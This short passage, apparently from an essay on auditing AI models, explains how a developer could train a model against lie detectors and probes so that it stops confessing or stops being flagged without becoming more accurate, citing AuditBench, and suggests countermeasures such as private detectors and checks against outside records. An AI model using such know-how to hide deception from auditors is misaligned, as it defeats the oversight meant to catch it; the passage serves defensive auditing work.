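A developer may also train a model against the detectors. *AuditBench* shows that modest training can stop a model from confessing. In principle, a developer who knew which probe an auditor used could also train the model until the probe no longer flagged it, without making its answers more accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues have published their dataset to help others build better probes, but a developer can also use it to test a model before release. Auditors can make evasion harder by keeping some detectors private and training new ones for each audit. They should also keep checking answers against outside records, because a developer can pass that check only by letting the model give the right answer.
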